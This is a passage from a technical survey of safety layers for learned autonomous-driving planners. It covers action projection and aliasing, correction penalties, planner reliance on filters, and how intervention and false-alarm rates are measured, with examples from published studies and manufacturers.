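Krasowski and colleagues compared these records, and the three ways of enforcing safe actions, on two simulated tasks. The tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying a drone that moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances within fixed limits. All the layers used the same precomputed invariant set. The study tested five algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO) and ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

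Planners without a safety layer broke the safety limits during training, even after their performance had levelled off, while those with a layer never did. When the software stored only the proposed action, replacement had the highest average reward on the drone task and intervened less often than projection. Adding a penalty, even a constant one, then raised the reward and reduced interventions for both methods. With the penalty, both did better than the average planner trained without a layer.

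Storing the executed action helped projection on the drone task but hurt replacement, especially with PPO. On the pendulum, also a simple task, it could hurt projection too. When PPO picked from a list of actions, planners trained this way under projection still needed correction in 28% of steps after training, while those trained with the penalty needed none. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and storing executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

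Krasowski and colleagues think the results are likely to carry over to real systems, because engineers often reduce a complex system to a simple model with a disturbance added. This argument is good for the checker, which can work with such a model, but weaker for the planner, which still has to learn from the whole traffic scene. Both tasks also reward staying close to a point that is itself safe, so safety and performance rarely conflict, whereas a driver who wants to make progress in dense traffic often has to stay near the limit of what is safe. The ranking of the three methods is therefore weak evidence about driving, and Krasowski and colleagues ask for tests on harder tasks. The benefit of a penalty is more likely to carry over, because it has a simple explanation.

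### Two proposals, one reward

Suppose that, from the same state, the planner proposes an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² in one training run and 2.0 m/s² in another. The filter reduces both to 0.56 m/s², so the car reaches the same next state and earns the same reward. These results therefore don't train the planner to propose the milder acceleration. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

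A penalty proportional to the squared correction separates the two proposals. With a weight of 0.1, the penalties are

- 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.56)² ≈ 0.006;
- 0.1 × (2.0 − 0.56)² ≈ 0.21.

The planner now loses more reward the further its proposal exceeds the cap, so training pushes its proposals back towards the safe range. A constant penalty would separate safe proposals from unsafe ones, but it would penalise 0.8 and 2.0 m/s² equally. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which planners trained with proportional penalties often did better than those trained with constant penalties or none. They also cite a later study that confirmed this on real drones.

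When actions have several components, such as steering and acceleration, projection maps to a single point all unsafe proposals that lie on the same line perpendicular to the boundary. At a corner, where two limits meet, it maps a wedge of proposals to the corner itself.

Replacement produces even more aliasing, since every unsafe proposal in a given state leads to the same fallback or the same random draw. Yet it did better than projection in the benchmark when there was no penalty. This is probably because a random safe action or a hard stop usually earns less reward than a good action, so the replacement acts as a penalty. Projection substitutes the nearest safe action, which may be almost as good as the best one, so the planner loses little reward by continuing to make unsafe proposals.

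In principle, a penalty on corrections doesn't change how well the planner can drive, because a planner that relies on corrections could instead propose the corrected actions itself, drive identically and avoid the penalty. But proposals vary during training, and some of those aimed just below the safety layer's limit will exceed it. A heavy penalty can therefore teach the planner to drive more cautiously than safety requires. In the extreme case, the car avoids every penalty by staying far away from all other traffic.

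### The filter in the environment or in the policy

During training, engineers can treat a projection filter as part of the environment, so that the planner outputs its raw proposal and receives only the result. Alternatively, they can make the filter the last layer of the planner's network, so that the training algorithm also computes how the executed action depends on the proposal.

Most of these algorithms train two networks. The actor is the planner, and the critic estimates the long-run reward of an action. The algorithm changes the actor so that its actions move in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Suppose the best acceleration in the current state is 0.3 m/s², and the planner proposes 2.0 m/s².

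When the filter is part of the environment, the critic scores proposals. Every proposal above the cap of 0.56 m/s² has the same outcome, so an accurate critic is flat there and the actor gets no gradient to follow. When the filter is part of the policy, the critic scores executed actions, and its slope at 0.56 m/s² correctly points down towards 0.3 m/s². But the algorithm multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal, which is zero above the cap, so the actor again receives no correction.

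Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same whether the safety layer is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy, so the placement affects only how well training finds it. They also prove that the two placements give identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which draw actions at random and estimate the value of states instead of actions. The placements differ for planners that always give the same output in the same state. For these planners, the environment version has an advantage because the critic's errors can leave a slope where the exact value would be flat, whereas the slope in the policy version is exactly zero.

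The remedies also differ. A penalty in the reward works when the filter is in the environment, but it can't undo the multiplication by zero when the filter is in the policy. Engineers usually add the size of the correction to the actor's loss instead. This covers only the current step, and in one of the paper's illustrations it brought the proposal only to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, which estimates all future penalties from the raw proposal. In their experiments, action aliasing did more damage when the filter was in the policy, but with suitable remedies this version matched or beat the improved environment version on a range of tasks.

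For driving, it is usually better to start by treating the safety layer as part of the environment. This works with any layer and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Treating the layer as part of the policy requires a filter that the software can differentiate, and the analysis assumes a convex safe set. A checker that only returns yes or no, or a layer that switches to a stored manoeuvre, doesn't provide such a filter.

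### Does the layer limit how good the planner can become?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a safety layer need not lower the performance a planner can eventually reach, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest invariant set. If a planner is within ε of the best possible performance in the filtered environment, then the planner combined with that filter is within ε of the performance of the best policy that is always safe.

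The proof is short. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for executing action *a* in state *s* plus the expected future reward. In the filtered world, the planner can propose anything, and the car executes the filter's output. That output is always a safe action, and the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the planner can obtain every safe action by proposing it. Therefore

max of *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>exec</sub>) over all proposals = max of *Q*(*s*, *a*) over all safe actions.

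This is true in every state, so the two problems have the same equation for the best long-run reward, and that equation has only one solution.

The theorem's conditions are hard for a car to meet. The first is that the filter must be perfect. At 20 m/s, an RSS layer requires a gap of 40.4 m between the two cars, although a checker that tests each proposal could allow 35 m. A planner trained under the RSS layer therefore can't learn to follow at 36 m. The proof then shows only that it can become the best planner among those that keep to the RSS distance. If all cars were 5 m long, a lane would carry about 12% fewer of them with 40.4 m gaps than with 35 m gaps.

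The environment must also behave the same way throughout training and use, but traffic differs between cities, and other drivers may react differently to an automated car once they are used to it. The filter's output must also depend only on the current state and proposal. A layer with a stored manoeuvre or a minimum dwell time has a memory, so its response to the same proposal in the same traffic can vary. To restore the condition, engineers would have to include the stored manoeuvre and the timer in the state and let the planner observe both.

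Every training run must start inside the invariant set, but the simulator used to test SanDRA often started runs outside it. The theorem covers only the result of unlimited training with an algorithm that converges. Oh et al. leave open how fast the planner learns.

The experiments used a small simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks. In one task, the car drove to a goal among four pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it drove around a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. The experiments tested two filters, both based on a learned fallback. One relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps and accepted a proposal only if the car could stop.

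Training with the simulation-based filter produced no violations over five random seeds. Training with the filter based on the network's estimate produced some, though fewer than the two methods without a filter. The filtered planners eventually earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the planner with the simulation-based filter learned fastest and ended with the highest reward, probably because the filter removed many useless attempts to drive through the wall. On the other task, the car often had a clear path to the goal, and the filter made little difference to the speed of learning.

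These results show that a planner can perform well with a good filter in place, but they don't test the theorem closely, since neither filter was known to be perfect. Nothing else moved in the simulation, and the car could safely stop anywhere, so caution did little to reduce performance.

### Relying on the layer

The theorem covers the planner and the filter as a pair, and a planner that performs very well with the filter can perform terribly without it. Suppose the reward is only for progress and the software stores proposed actions without a penalty. A follower that proposes 2 m/s² in every state then does very well behind a leader driving at a steady 20 m/s. The barrier filter reduces each proposal, and the car settles at the leader's speed, 36 m behind. The planner has learned nothing about following another car, because the filter does it.

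If someone switches the filter off at that point, the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and hits the leader six seconds later at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). The same happens if the filter is working but has lost track of the leader. A planner that had learned to keep its distance might have detected the leader on its own and slowed down. Relying on the filter removes this second chance to avoid a collision, which isn't part of the safety proof but is valuable on the road.

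Changing the layer can also cause problems. If a new version replaces rejected proposals with full braking instead of trimming them, this follower will alternate between hard braking and acceleration. The car stays safe if the new layer is verified, but the ride may be very uncomfortable. Engineers should therefore retest the planner with the new layer and may have to retrain it.

The simplest protection is to penalize corrections, because a planner that always proposed 2 m/s² would then receive a penalty of 0.4 per step at the weight used above. This doesn't guarantee that the planner is safe without the layer. Engineers can test how much a planner relies on its layer by running it in simulation with the layer switched off and seeing how soon and how badly it fails.

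### Imitation with a fail-safe layer

During imitation learning, a safety layer matters only if the planner also drives in a simulator, because a planner trained purely on recordings does no driving for the layer to correct. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) uses a method with simulated driving. A second network learns to distinguish the planner's driving from the human recordings, and the planner learns to make this difficult.

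"Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning" shows that using the safety layer throughout training limits how fast imitation error builds up. The total error grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive, *T*, provided that training has brought the planner's behaviour close to the human's. If engineers add the layer only after training, the error can grow with *T*².

A safety layer added after training can push a planner into situations it was not trained for. In one example, the human driver always follows the car ahead at a constant distance. The trained planner occasionally drifts too close, but it has learned to recover. A safety layer added afterwards blocks that unsafe state, and the only action left takes the car onto the side strip. The planner has no training there, so the car stays on the strip for the rest of the drive.

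If the chance of drifting is 1 in 10,000 per step, the car spends an average of half a step on the side strip in a drive of 100 steps. In a drive of 1,000 steps, it spends about 48 steps there, nearly a hundred times as many for a drive ten times as long. A planner trained with the layer would have been on the side strip during training and could have learned to return.

The layer avoids some of the aliasing that projection causes. It divides the possible accelerations into a grid of boxes and checks which boxes are entirely safe. If a proposal falls in an unsafe box, the layer moves it to the nearest safe box and keeps its position within the box, so different proposals from the same box stay different. But the output jumps at the edges of the boxes, which can make training harder.

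Geiger and Straehle tested the method on about 1,500 trajectories of roughly 20 s each, recorded on a German motorway. The planner controlled one car while the others followed their recorded paths. The table gives the results for the planner's two output types. The distance from the human driver's path is averaged over four seconds.

| Training and use | Average distance from human path | Runs with a crash or off the road |
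|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0.47 / 0.44 m | 13% / 11% |
| No layer, penalty for collisions | 0.48 / 0.53 m | 22% / 11% |
| Layer added after training | 0.60 / 0.59 m | 0% / 0% |
| Layer in training and use | 0.59 / 0.58 m | 0% / 0% |

Unlike the collision penalty, the safety layer prevented every crash. But training with it reduced the imitation error by only about a centimetre. Four seconds may be too short for the predicted difference to appear, since a car that gets stuck loses most of its time after that. The quadratic growth is also a worst case, and ordinary motorway driving may contain few of the situations that produce it.

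### The case for training without the layer

The strongest practical objection to training with the safety layer is that it slows training. In the motorway lane-change study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, the mask made training steps almost 50 times slower, yet the network without memory reached its goal less often when trained with the mask than when the mask was added only after training. One study can't settle which approach is better, but this is one of the few direct comparisons in traffic.

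A simulated crash harms no one, so a planner can safely train in a simulator without a safety layer. Krasowski and colleagues note that unprotected planners may even learn more about how the world works, because they see the results of unsafe actions. A planner trained without a particular layer also can't learn to rely on it, so engineers can change the layer without checking whether the planner had adapted to the old one.

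Further training can also damage a planner that already drives well. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, took a trained planner that collided or left the drivable area in 244 of 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. They compared two repairs. One used reinforcement learning to adjust all the planner's parameters. The other left the planner unchanged and trained a small extra network to correct the trajectory only when the planner seems to be heading into danger and recovery still looks possible.

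| Unsafe scenarios | Original planner | All parameters retrained | Planner unchanged, correction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 244 originally unsafe | 244 | 133 | 127 |
| Among the 1,464 originally safe | 0 | 593 | 13 |
| Total | 244 | 726 | 140 |

Retraining fixed nearly as many failures as the added correction, but it caused almost 600 new ones. The comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage, because Guan and Li retrained the planner only on scenarios in which it had failed. Including ordinary scenarios might have preserved more of its ability. The retraining also didn't include a safety layer, so the result suggests that changing a good planner is risky but provides little evidence about layers in particular. Engineers who fine-tune a planner with its layer should keep ordinary driving in the training data and test the scenarios that the planner used to handle well.

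The added correction was active 1.2% of the time in the originally safe scenarios and 39% of the time in the others. It is not a verified safety layer, because Guan and Li's proof that the car can return to safety assumes exact knowledge of which states are recoverable, and the real system estimates this with two neural networks. In their detailed example, a car is slowing for a red light when another vehicle pulls out from the side, and the correction avoids a collision by speeding the car up. A verified layer would still have to check that manoeuvre before the car carried it out.

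## Measuring how often the layer intervenes and whether it needed to

Guan and Li's added correction was active far more often in scenarios where the original planner had failed than in those it had handled safely. The planner and the correction were the same in both groups, so an intervention rate depends on the traffic as well as the software. It also depends on how a study counts interventions and how cautious the checker is. A low rate may mean that the planner drives well or that the checker misses dangers.

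### One drive, several measures

Studies of safety layers report at least five different quantities:

- the share of planning steps in which the layer changed or replaced the proposal;
- the share of driving time under the fallback;
- the number of interventions per kilometre or per hour;
- the size of the correction, for example in m/s² of acceleration;
- the duration of each intervention.

Suppose three cars each drive for an hour at about 20 m/s, planning ten times a second, and the layer overrides 360 of each car's 36,000 planning steps.

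| What the layer does | Share of steps | Interventions per 100 km | Duration of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trims the acceleration by 0.1 m/s² in isolated steps | 1% | 500 | 0.1 s |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² on 12 occasions | 1% | 17 | 3 s |
| Stops once in a live lane | 1% | 1.4 | 36 s |

The layer intervenes in the same share of steps in all three cars, but the effects differ. Passengers in the first car would notice nothing, each intervention slows the second by 12 m/s, and the third is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

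The share of steps at which the layer intervenes can also differ widely from the share of time the fallback drives, because one rejected plan may start a long manoeuvre. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot used its fallback for at least 12.45 s after each switch. If it switched ten times in an hour with 36,000 checks, the layer would intervene at about 0.03% of checks, but the fallback would drive for about 3.5% of the time.

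Collision rates per kilometre depend on how far the car drives, so readers need the distance to interpret them. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer to VAD, a planner that drives from camera images, and tests it on 220 simulated routes. Collisions fell by 17%, from 117 to 97. Collisions per kilometre fell more, by 31%, from 8.19 to 5.62, because the car with the layer drove about a fifth further before its routes ended.

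The same paper shows that a car can appear safe because it stands still. On the first 36 routes, removing the part of the layer that rewards progress cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22.

Corrections can become larger on average even as they become less frequent. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests barrier-type filters on cruise-control policies that had finished training. One filter assumed a single model of the car, while the adaptive filter used several models and added a safety margin based on its recent prediction errors. The adaptive filter corrected 6.63% of steps, compared with 8.11% for the single-model filter, but its mean correction was slightly larger, at 0.0183 compared with 0.0177 on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full drive). If those means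 cover all steps, the adaptive filter's average correction in a corrected step was about a quarter larger.

Neither measure shows how well the filters worked. The car kept the required distance throughout 74.4% of runs with the single-model filter, 94.3% with the adaptive filter, and 99.0% with a third filter that had to satisfy eight models at once. The third filter's mean correction was 0.0179, almost the same as the single-model filter's.

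### SafetyNet in San Francisco

An early road test shows what intervention figures can and can't establish. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which a learned planner with a rule-based safety layer drove a car in downtown San Francisco. The team worked at Level 5, then the automated-driving division of Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet. The planner was a neural network trained to imitate 300 hours of human driving. Its inputs were the positions of other road users, a detailed map and the route.

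The layer applied three groups of checks to each trajectory:

1. Could the car physically follow it, given limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes)?
2. Did it obey stop signs, red lights and right of way, and stay on the drivable surface?
3. Did it stay clear of the predicted positions of other road users, with enough distance and time to spare?

If a trajectory failed the checks, the layer generated alternatives along the lane that held the speed, kept a distance from the car ahead or made an emergency stop. It applied the same checks to these and, of those that passed, executed the one closest to the network's own trajectory.

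Vitelli and colleagues first tested the system in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving held out from training. The figures are events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Planner alone | With layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (within 5 cm of an obstacle or the road edge) | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92.3% |
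| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A close call meant coming within 25 cm of another road user, having less than 1.5 s before a collision, or having less than 1 s of following time. Passiveness meant that the car had fallen behind the recorded human driver and was more than 5 m/s slower. Passive events rose by 63 per 1,000 miles while collisions fell by 87, a trade-off that Vitelli and colleagues accept.

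The drop in collisions is too large to be chance, but the rate with the layer is uncertain. At an average of 15 mph, 80 hours of driving would cover 1,200 miles, so a rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles would mean only five or six collisions.

On the road, the car drove more than 150 miles with human safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues don't say how many times it intervened. If the car averaged 15 mph, the test lasted about ten hours and the fallback drove for about 47 minutes. That could be 1,400 interventions of 2 s each, or about nine per mile, or it could be 140 interventions of 20 s each, or about one per mile.

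They also don't show how many interventions were necessary. If the simulated collision rate carried over to the road, the planner alone would have had about 14 collisions in 150 miles. The 47 minutes of fallback driving come to more than three minutes per collision, so most of that time probably didn't go to avoiding crashes. The layer was also meant to prevent traffic violations and smooth the ride, which would account for some of the rest.

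The causes of interventions are more useful to a builder than the total number. In simulation, the main causes were trajectories that left the drivable surface, overlapped the predicted position of a moving road user, left too little distance, required impossible steering or hit a stationary obstacle. Vitelli and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and traced several to the network. It cut corners too tightly and treated buses as if they were car-sized. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights, which they attribute to the artificial disturbances they added to the training data.

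The layer also missed some failures. It set no minimum distance from lane boundaries and didn't fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. In one simulated case, an accepted trajectory had taken the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance to the side.

Vitelli and colleagues describe the layer as providing safety guarantees, but its collision check relies on predicted motion and sets no bound on how far other road users may depart from the prediction. In the case near the dividing line, accepting a plan also did not ensure a good fallback in the next cycle. SafetyNet is therefore a rule-based sanity check, and its results are empirical.

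### Rates from other systems

Later studies report rates over many kinds of planner, mostly in simulation.

| Study | Planner | Checker | Setting | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitelli and colleagues | Imitation-trained network | Rules on predicted motion | San Francisco streets | Fallback drives 7.9% of the time |
| Le Large and colleagues | FlowDrive\* | Two-second collision forecast | nuPlan | Emergency braking in 0.31% of steps |
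| Le Large and colleagues | FlowDrive\* and PDM-Closed together | Same | nuPlan | Emergency braking in 0.12% of steps |
| Guan and Li | Trained planner with a correction network | Learned estimates of recoverability | nuPlan | Active 1.2% or 39% of the time, depending on the scenarios |
| Lin and colleagues | Language model | Set-based reachability, without traffic rules | Simulated motorway | Fallback in 3.8–7.9% of steps |
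| Bombarda and colleagues | Reinforcement-trained networks | Hand-written rules | Simulated motorway | 15–63% of decisions changed |
| Zhou and colleagues | Cruise-control policies, mostly learned | Barrier filter with one model, or adaptive | Simulated car-following | 8.11% or 6.63% of steps corrected |

These figures can't be used to rank the layers. Bombarda and colleagues' rate includes changes unrelated to safety, and Lin and colleagues' rate rises to about 26% when the check includes traffic rules. Rates measured during training would also differ, because the planner is still changing then.

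Some studies of safety layers don't report how often the layer intervenes. For example, Ku and Lyu report collisions and driving scores for PC-Diffuser, but not how often its filter changed the speed in ordinary traffic.

### Mostly false alarms

An intervention rate combines the planner's errors with the checker's caution. Let *p* be the share of plans that are unsafe, *s* the share of unsafe plans that the checker catches, and *f* the share of safe plans that it rejects. Then

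intervention rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

An intervention rate of 1% could come from a poor planner with a perfect checker (*p* = 1%, *f* = 0) or a perfect planner with an overcautious checker (*p* = 0, *f* = 1%), and the rate alone doesn't show which.

When unsafe plans are rare, most of a checker's rejections can be false alarms even if it is very accurate. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, and the checker rejects every unsafe plan and 0.1% of the safe ones. At ten plans a second, the planner produces 36,000 plans in an hour of driving. The checker rejects about 3.6 unsafe plans and 36 safe ones, so about 91% of its rejections are false alarms. If each rejection causes a separate intervention, the safety layer intervenes unnecessarily about once every 100 seconds.

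Keeping the same checker and changing only the planner gives:

| Unsafe plans | Needed interventions per hour | Unnecessary ones per hour | Share unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 360 | 36 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 36 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 | 36 | 99% |

As the planner improves, total interventions fall toward 36 an hour, and only a less cautious checker could bring them below that. The share of interventions that are unnecessary rises, even though the checker is no worse. If one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, the false-alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, to 0.01%, to bring that share down to half.

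The total intervention rate also hardly changes if the checker misses unsafe plans. If it caught only half of them in the 1-in-10,000 case, interventions would fall from 39.6 to 37.8 an hour. Nobody watching the rate would notice, although the layer would let through nearly two unsafe plans an hour.

### Changing one part at a time

Builders can separate the two sources by running different planners under the same checker. When Le Large and colleagues did this, the car performed emergency braking in 0.31% of steps with FlowDrive\* and 0.14% with PDM-Closed. The difference comes from the planners and the situations they drove into.

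But the order reversed when both planners made proposals for the same car. PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive\* in 0.37%. One possible reason is that when a planner driving alone fails, the car brakes. In the combined system, the other planner often drives on, and the checker keeps testing the failing planner in much the same situation. A failure rate measured in one system therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

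Testing the checker on a careful human driver, as in Pek and Althoff's recordings near Munich, gives an estimate of how often it would reject acceptable driving. Testing it on a deliberately bad planner shows whether it catches dangers. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) used a driving policy whose training had stopped early. In 30-second runs in four traffic scenarios, this policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions without the filter and none with it. This is good evidence that the filter can handle a bad planner, but it doesn't measure how often the filter would disturb a good one.

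Builders can also keep the planner and change the checker. Le Large and colleagues, for example, replaced each planner's built-in checker, which worked only below 5 m/s, with a shared checker of their own that also brakes about twice as hard.

| Planner | Emergency braking, built-in check | Emergency braking, shared check | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDrive\* | 0.29% of steps | 0.31% | 25 → 15 |
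| PDM-Closed | 0.16% of steps | 0.14% | 25 → 17 |

Collisions fell by about a third or more while the intervention rate stayed almost the same. The stronger brakes probably explain part of this, since a harder stop takes fewer steps.

Another option is to remove a single check. When *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* removed its check for overlapping vehicle outlines, collisions on 36 routes rose from 10 to 17. The distance driven changed by less than 0.2%, so here collisions per kilometre rose by almost the same proportion.

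### Replaying the moment without the layer

The most direct test of a single intervention is to find out what would have happened without it. In a simulator, this takes four steps:

1. Save the complete state of the scene whenever the layer intervenes.
2. Restart from that state with the layer switched off and the planner still driving.
3. Repeat the run with different plausible behaviour by the other road users.
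4. Count how often the car breaks the safety specification within a fixed time.

The planner has to keep replanning during the replay. The layer may reject a plan because of a problem in its fourth second, even though a newer plan would have corrected that problem long before then. Executing the rejected plan to the end would make the layer look more necessary than it was. The other vehicles must also be able to react, because a car that only follows its recorded path will hit a vehicle that has braked in front of it.

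Le Large and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often a whole system intervenes for each collision it prevents. Their check prevented about 24 at-fault collisions and rejected at least one planner's trajectory in about 1,170 steps. If a typical run of rejections lasted one second, or ten steps, there were about 117 runs, or roughly five for each collision prevented. Replaying the individual cases would show which rejections were needed.

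Whether an intervention is needed depends on the layer's guarantee. Suppose a car is following a leader 34 m ahead, both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the planner proposes to hold speed. The checker rejects this because the leader might brake at 8 m/s². A layer with a hard guarantee has to intervene here because it can't predict which leaders will brake, even though in nearly every replay the leader will drive on and the intervention will look unnecessary.

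An intervention can be correct even if it proves unnecessary in hindsight. Pek and Althoff sorted rejected plans by hand and counted a rejection as unjustified only if it came from an error such as a missing traffic rule. Engineers can fix such errors without weakening the proof. They can reduce correct but unnecessary interventions only by changing the assumptions or by training the planner to keep further from the limit.

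### Harmless obstacles and reachable goals

Staged tests can measure unnecessary interventions without any replay, because the designer knows beforehand whether an intervention is needed. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to place a stationary obstacle either in the car's lane or beside it. The planner was TransFuser++, a network that drives from camera and lidar data. To simulate the network failing to see the obstacle, they reused commands it had given on an empty road.

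The comparison is between two safety layers. The older one detects obstacles with a verifiable lidar method and brakes for any that seem close enough to matter, in any lane. The newer one also uses the network's estimate of the lane lines, so it can brake for obstacles in the car's own lane and only release the throttle for those in the next lane. Each figure covers ten runs.

| | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside lane: routes completed | Average time when completed |
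|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Older layer | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Newer layer | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The first column shows that both layers intervened when they had to. The second shows that the older layer stopped for a harmless obstacle in nine of ten runs, and the newer layer in three of ten. Even in its seven successful runs, the newer layer made the trip almost 50% longer, so counting only emergency stops would understate how much it interferes. The scene is simple, with no other traffic, and Bansal and colleagues assume that the lane lines are correct. But the two tests are easy enough for any builder to copy.

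A necessary intervention can still be harsher than it needs to be. When the obstacle was in its lane, the car in CARLA always stopped and never finished the route. In a separate test in nuPlan, the layer sent the obstacle's position to a planner that could replan, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

Robotics offers another way to measure overcaution. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study a planner that has to reach a goal without touching a block or the walls. For the 109 of 150 episodes with the start and goal on the same side of the block, they report how often the filter braked at least once and how often the planner neither reached the goal nor touched an obstacle. The first measure counts any interference, however brief, while the second shows when caution prevented the planner from finishing the task. A driving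 version could use routes that a competent human driver has completed without difficulty.

### How much driving is enough

Successive planning steps are not independent observations, because a car that is too close to its neighbour now will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later. Suppose the layer overrides 360 of the 360,000 steps in ten hours of driving, a rate of 0.1%. If the steps were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.09% to 0.11%. If the 360 steps came from 12 interventions of three seconds each, the estimate would rest on only 12 events, and the interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.17%.

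Published counts can shrink in the same way. Both of Mosaic's planners failed the check in 197 steps. At nuPlan's ten steps a second, that is about 20 seconds of emergency braking, perhaps spread over only one or two dozen situations.

The usual remedy is to resample whole drives or scenarios instead of single steps when computing the interval. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 controllers on the same 200 starting situations, for 2,400 runs in total. They resampled the situations, keeping the 12 runs from each one together. They found that adding a safety margin raised the share of safe runs by 4.54 percentage points (95% interval 3.63 to 5.54). In a smaller comparison of 180 runs, their adaptive filter did 2.22 points worse than one with a fixed margin, but the interval ran from −5.56 to +0.56, so the difference could be due to chance.

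*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses 50 simulated scenarios from 30 recorded drives. Resampling by drive gave intervals that mostly included zero, so the paper does not claim that its layer improved safety.

Small staged tests can reveal large differences between systems but can't measure rates precisely. Bansal and colleagues' seven completed routes out of ten are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Driving 150 miles without a collision would rule out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above about 20 per 1,000 miles. That would distinguish SafetyNet from its unprotected planner but wouldn't confirm its simulated rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles.

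The share of dangerous situations that the layer misses is the hardest quantity to measure, because such situations are rare in ordinary driving. To show with 95% confidence that the layer catches at least 99% of them, engineers need 299 independent dangerous situations with no misses. If a planner produces ten plans per second, one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, and unsafe plans come in runs of ten, then a car meets one such run about every three hours. Collecting 299 runs takes about 830 hours of driving.

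A much faster method is to collect known failures, as Ku and Lyu did with the 68 nuPlan scenarios in which their planner had collided. Such a set can reveal dangers the checker misses, but it can't be used to measure false alarms because it contains no scenes in which the planner was already safe. False alarms have to be measured in ordinary driving. Even ten hours would contain hundreds of them if the checker wrongly rejected one safe plan in a thousand.

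## Judging the safety layers that manufacturers describe

Vitelli and colleagues reported that the fallback drove 7.9% of the time in their road test. Companies that now put learned planners into robotaxis and production cars publish much less about their safety layers. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when too little technical detail was public to compare them. The public descriptions are still useful to an assessor because they often show what the planner and the checker share.

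### What the companies describe

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system that checks every trajectory the robotaxi's planner proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The system acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo doesn't say whether the car then brakes, follows a stored manoeuvre or picks another trajectory.

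Waymo's checker is AI-based and uses reinforcement learning and techniques inspired by generative AI. A learned system can still contain fixed limits that no network can override. Waymo doesn't specify whether a fixed rule or a network makes the final decision. If a network does, the layer is a learned critic.

General Motors puts guardrails around its learned planner. Agarwal (2026), who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, writes in *Compound AI* that the guardrails act directly on trajectories and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins, but does not say what happens to a trajectory that fails. Agarwal concedes that a network with guardrails is still hard to interpret and validate. To address this, GM has the network also output a map and the tracks of other road users in a form that engineers can read. Both the planner and the guardrails can use these outputs.

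NVIDIA's design is closer to the Simplex architecture. According to NVIDIA, its DRIVE AV software pairs an end-to-end stack, which runs the Alpamayo driving model, with a safety-certified perception and planning stack. A diagram by NVIDIA (2025) shows guardrails that lead to either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. In a speech covered by TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low.

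Low confidence is a weak trigger on its own, because a network can be confident and wrong. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo, without defining them. The Mercedes-Benz CLA has both stacks, and NVIDIA says the classical one provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. But a human driver supervises the CLA, so its record won't show how well the classical stack works without supervision.

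NVIDIA uses the name Halos for its whole safety programme, only part of which runs in the car. Halos OS is built on a certified operating system, and NVIDIA says rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking sit on top. Halos SAFE is a set of tools and procedures for collecting evidence from simulations, road tests and cars already in service. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* points out that Halos SAFE neither certifies a vehicle nor guarantees its safety.

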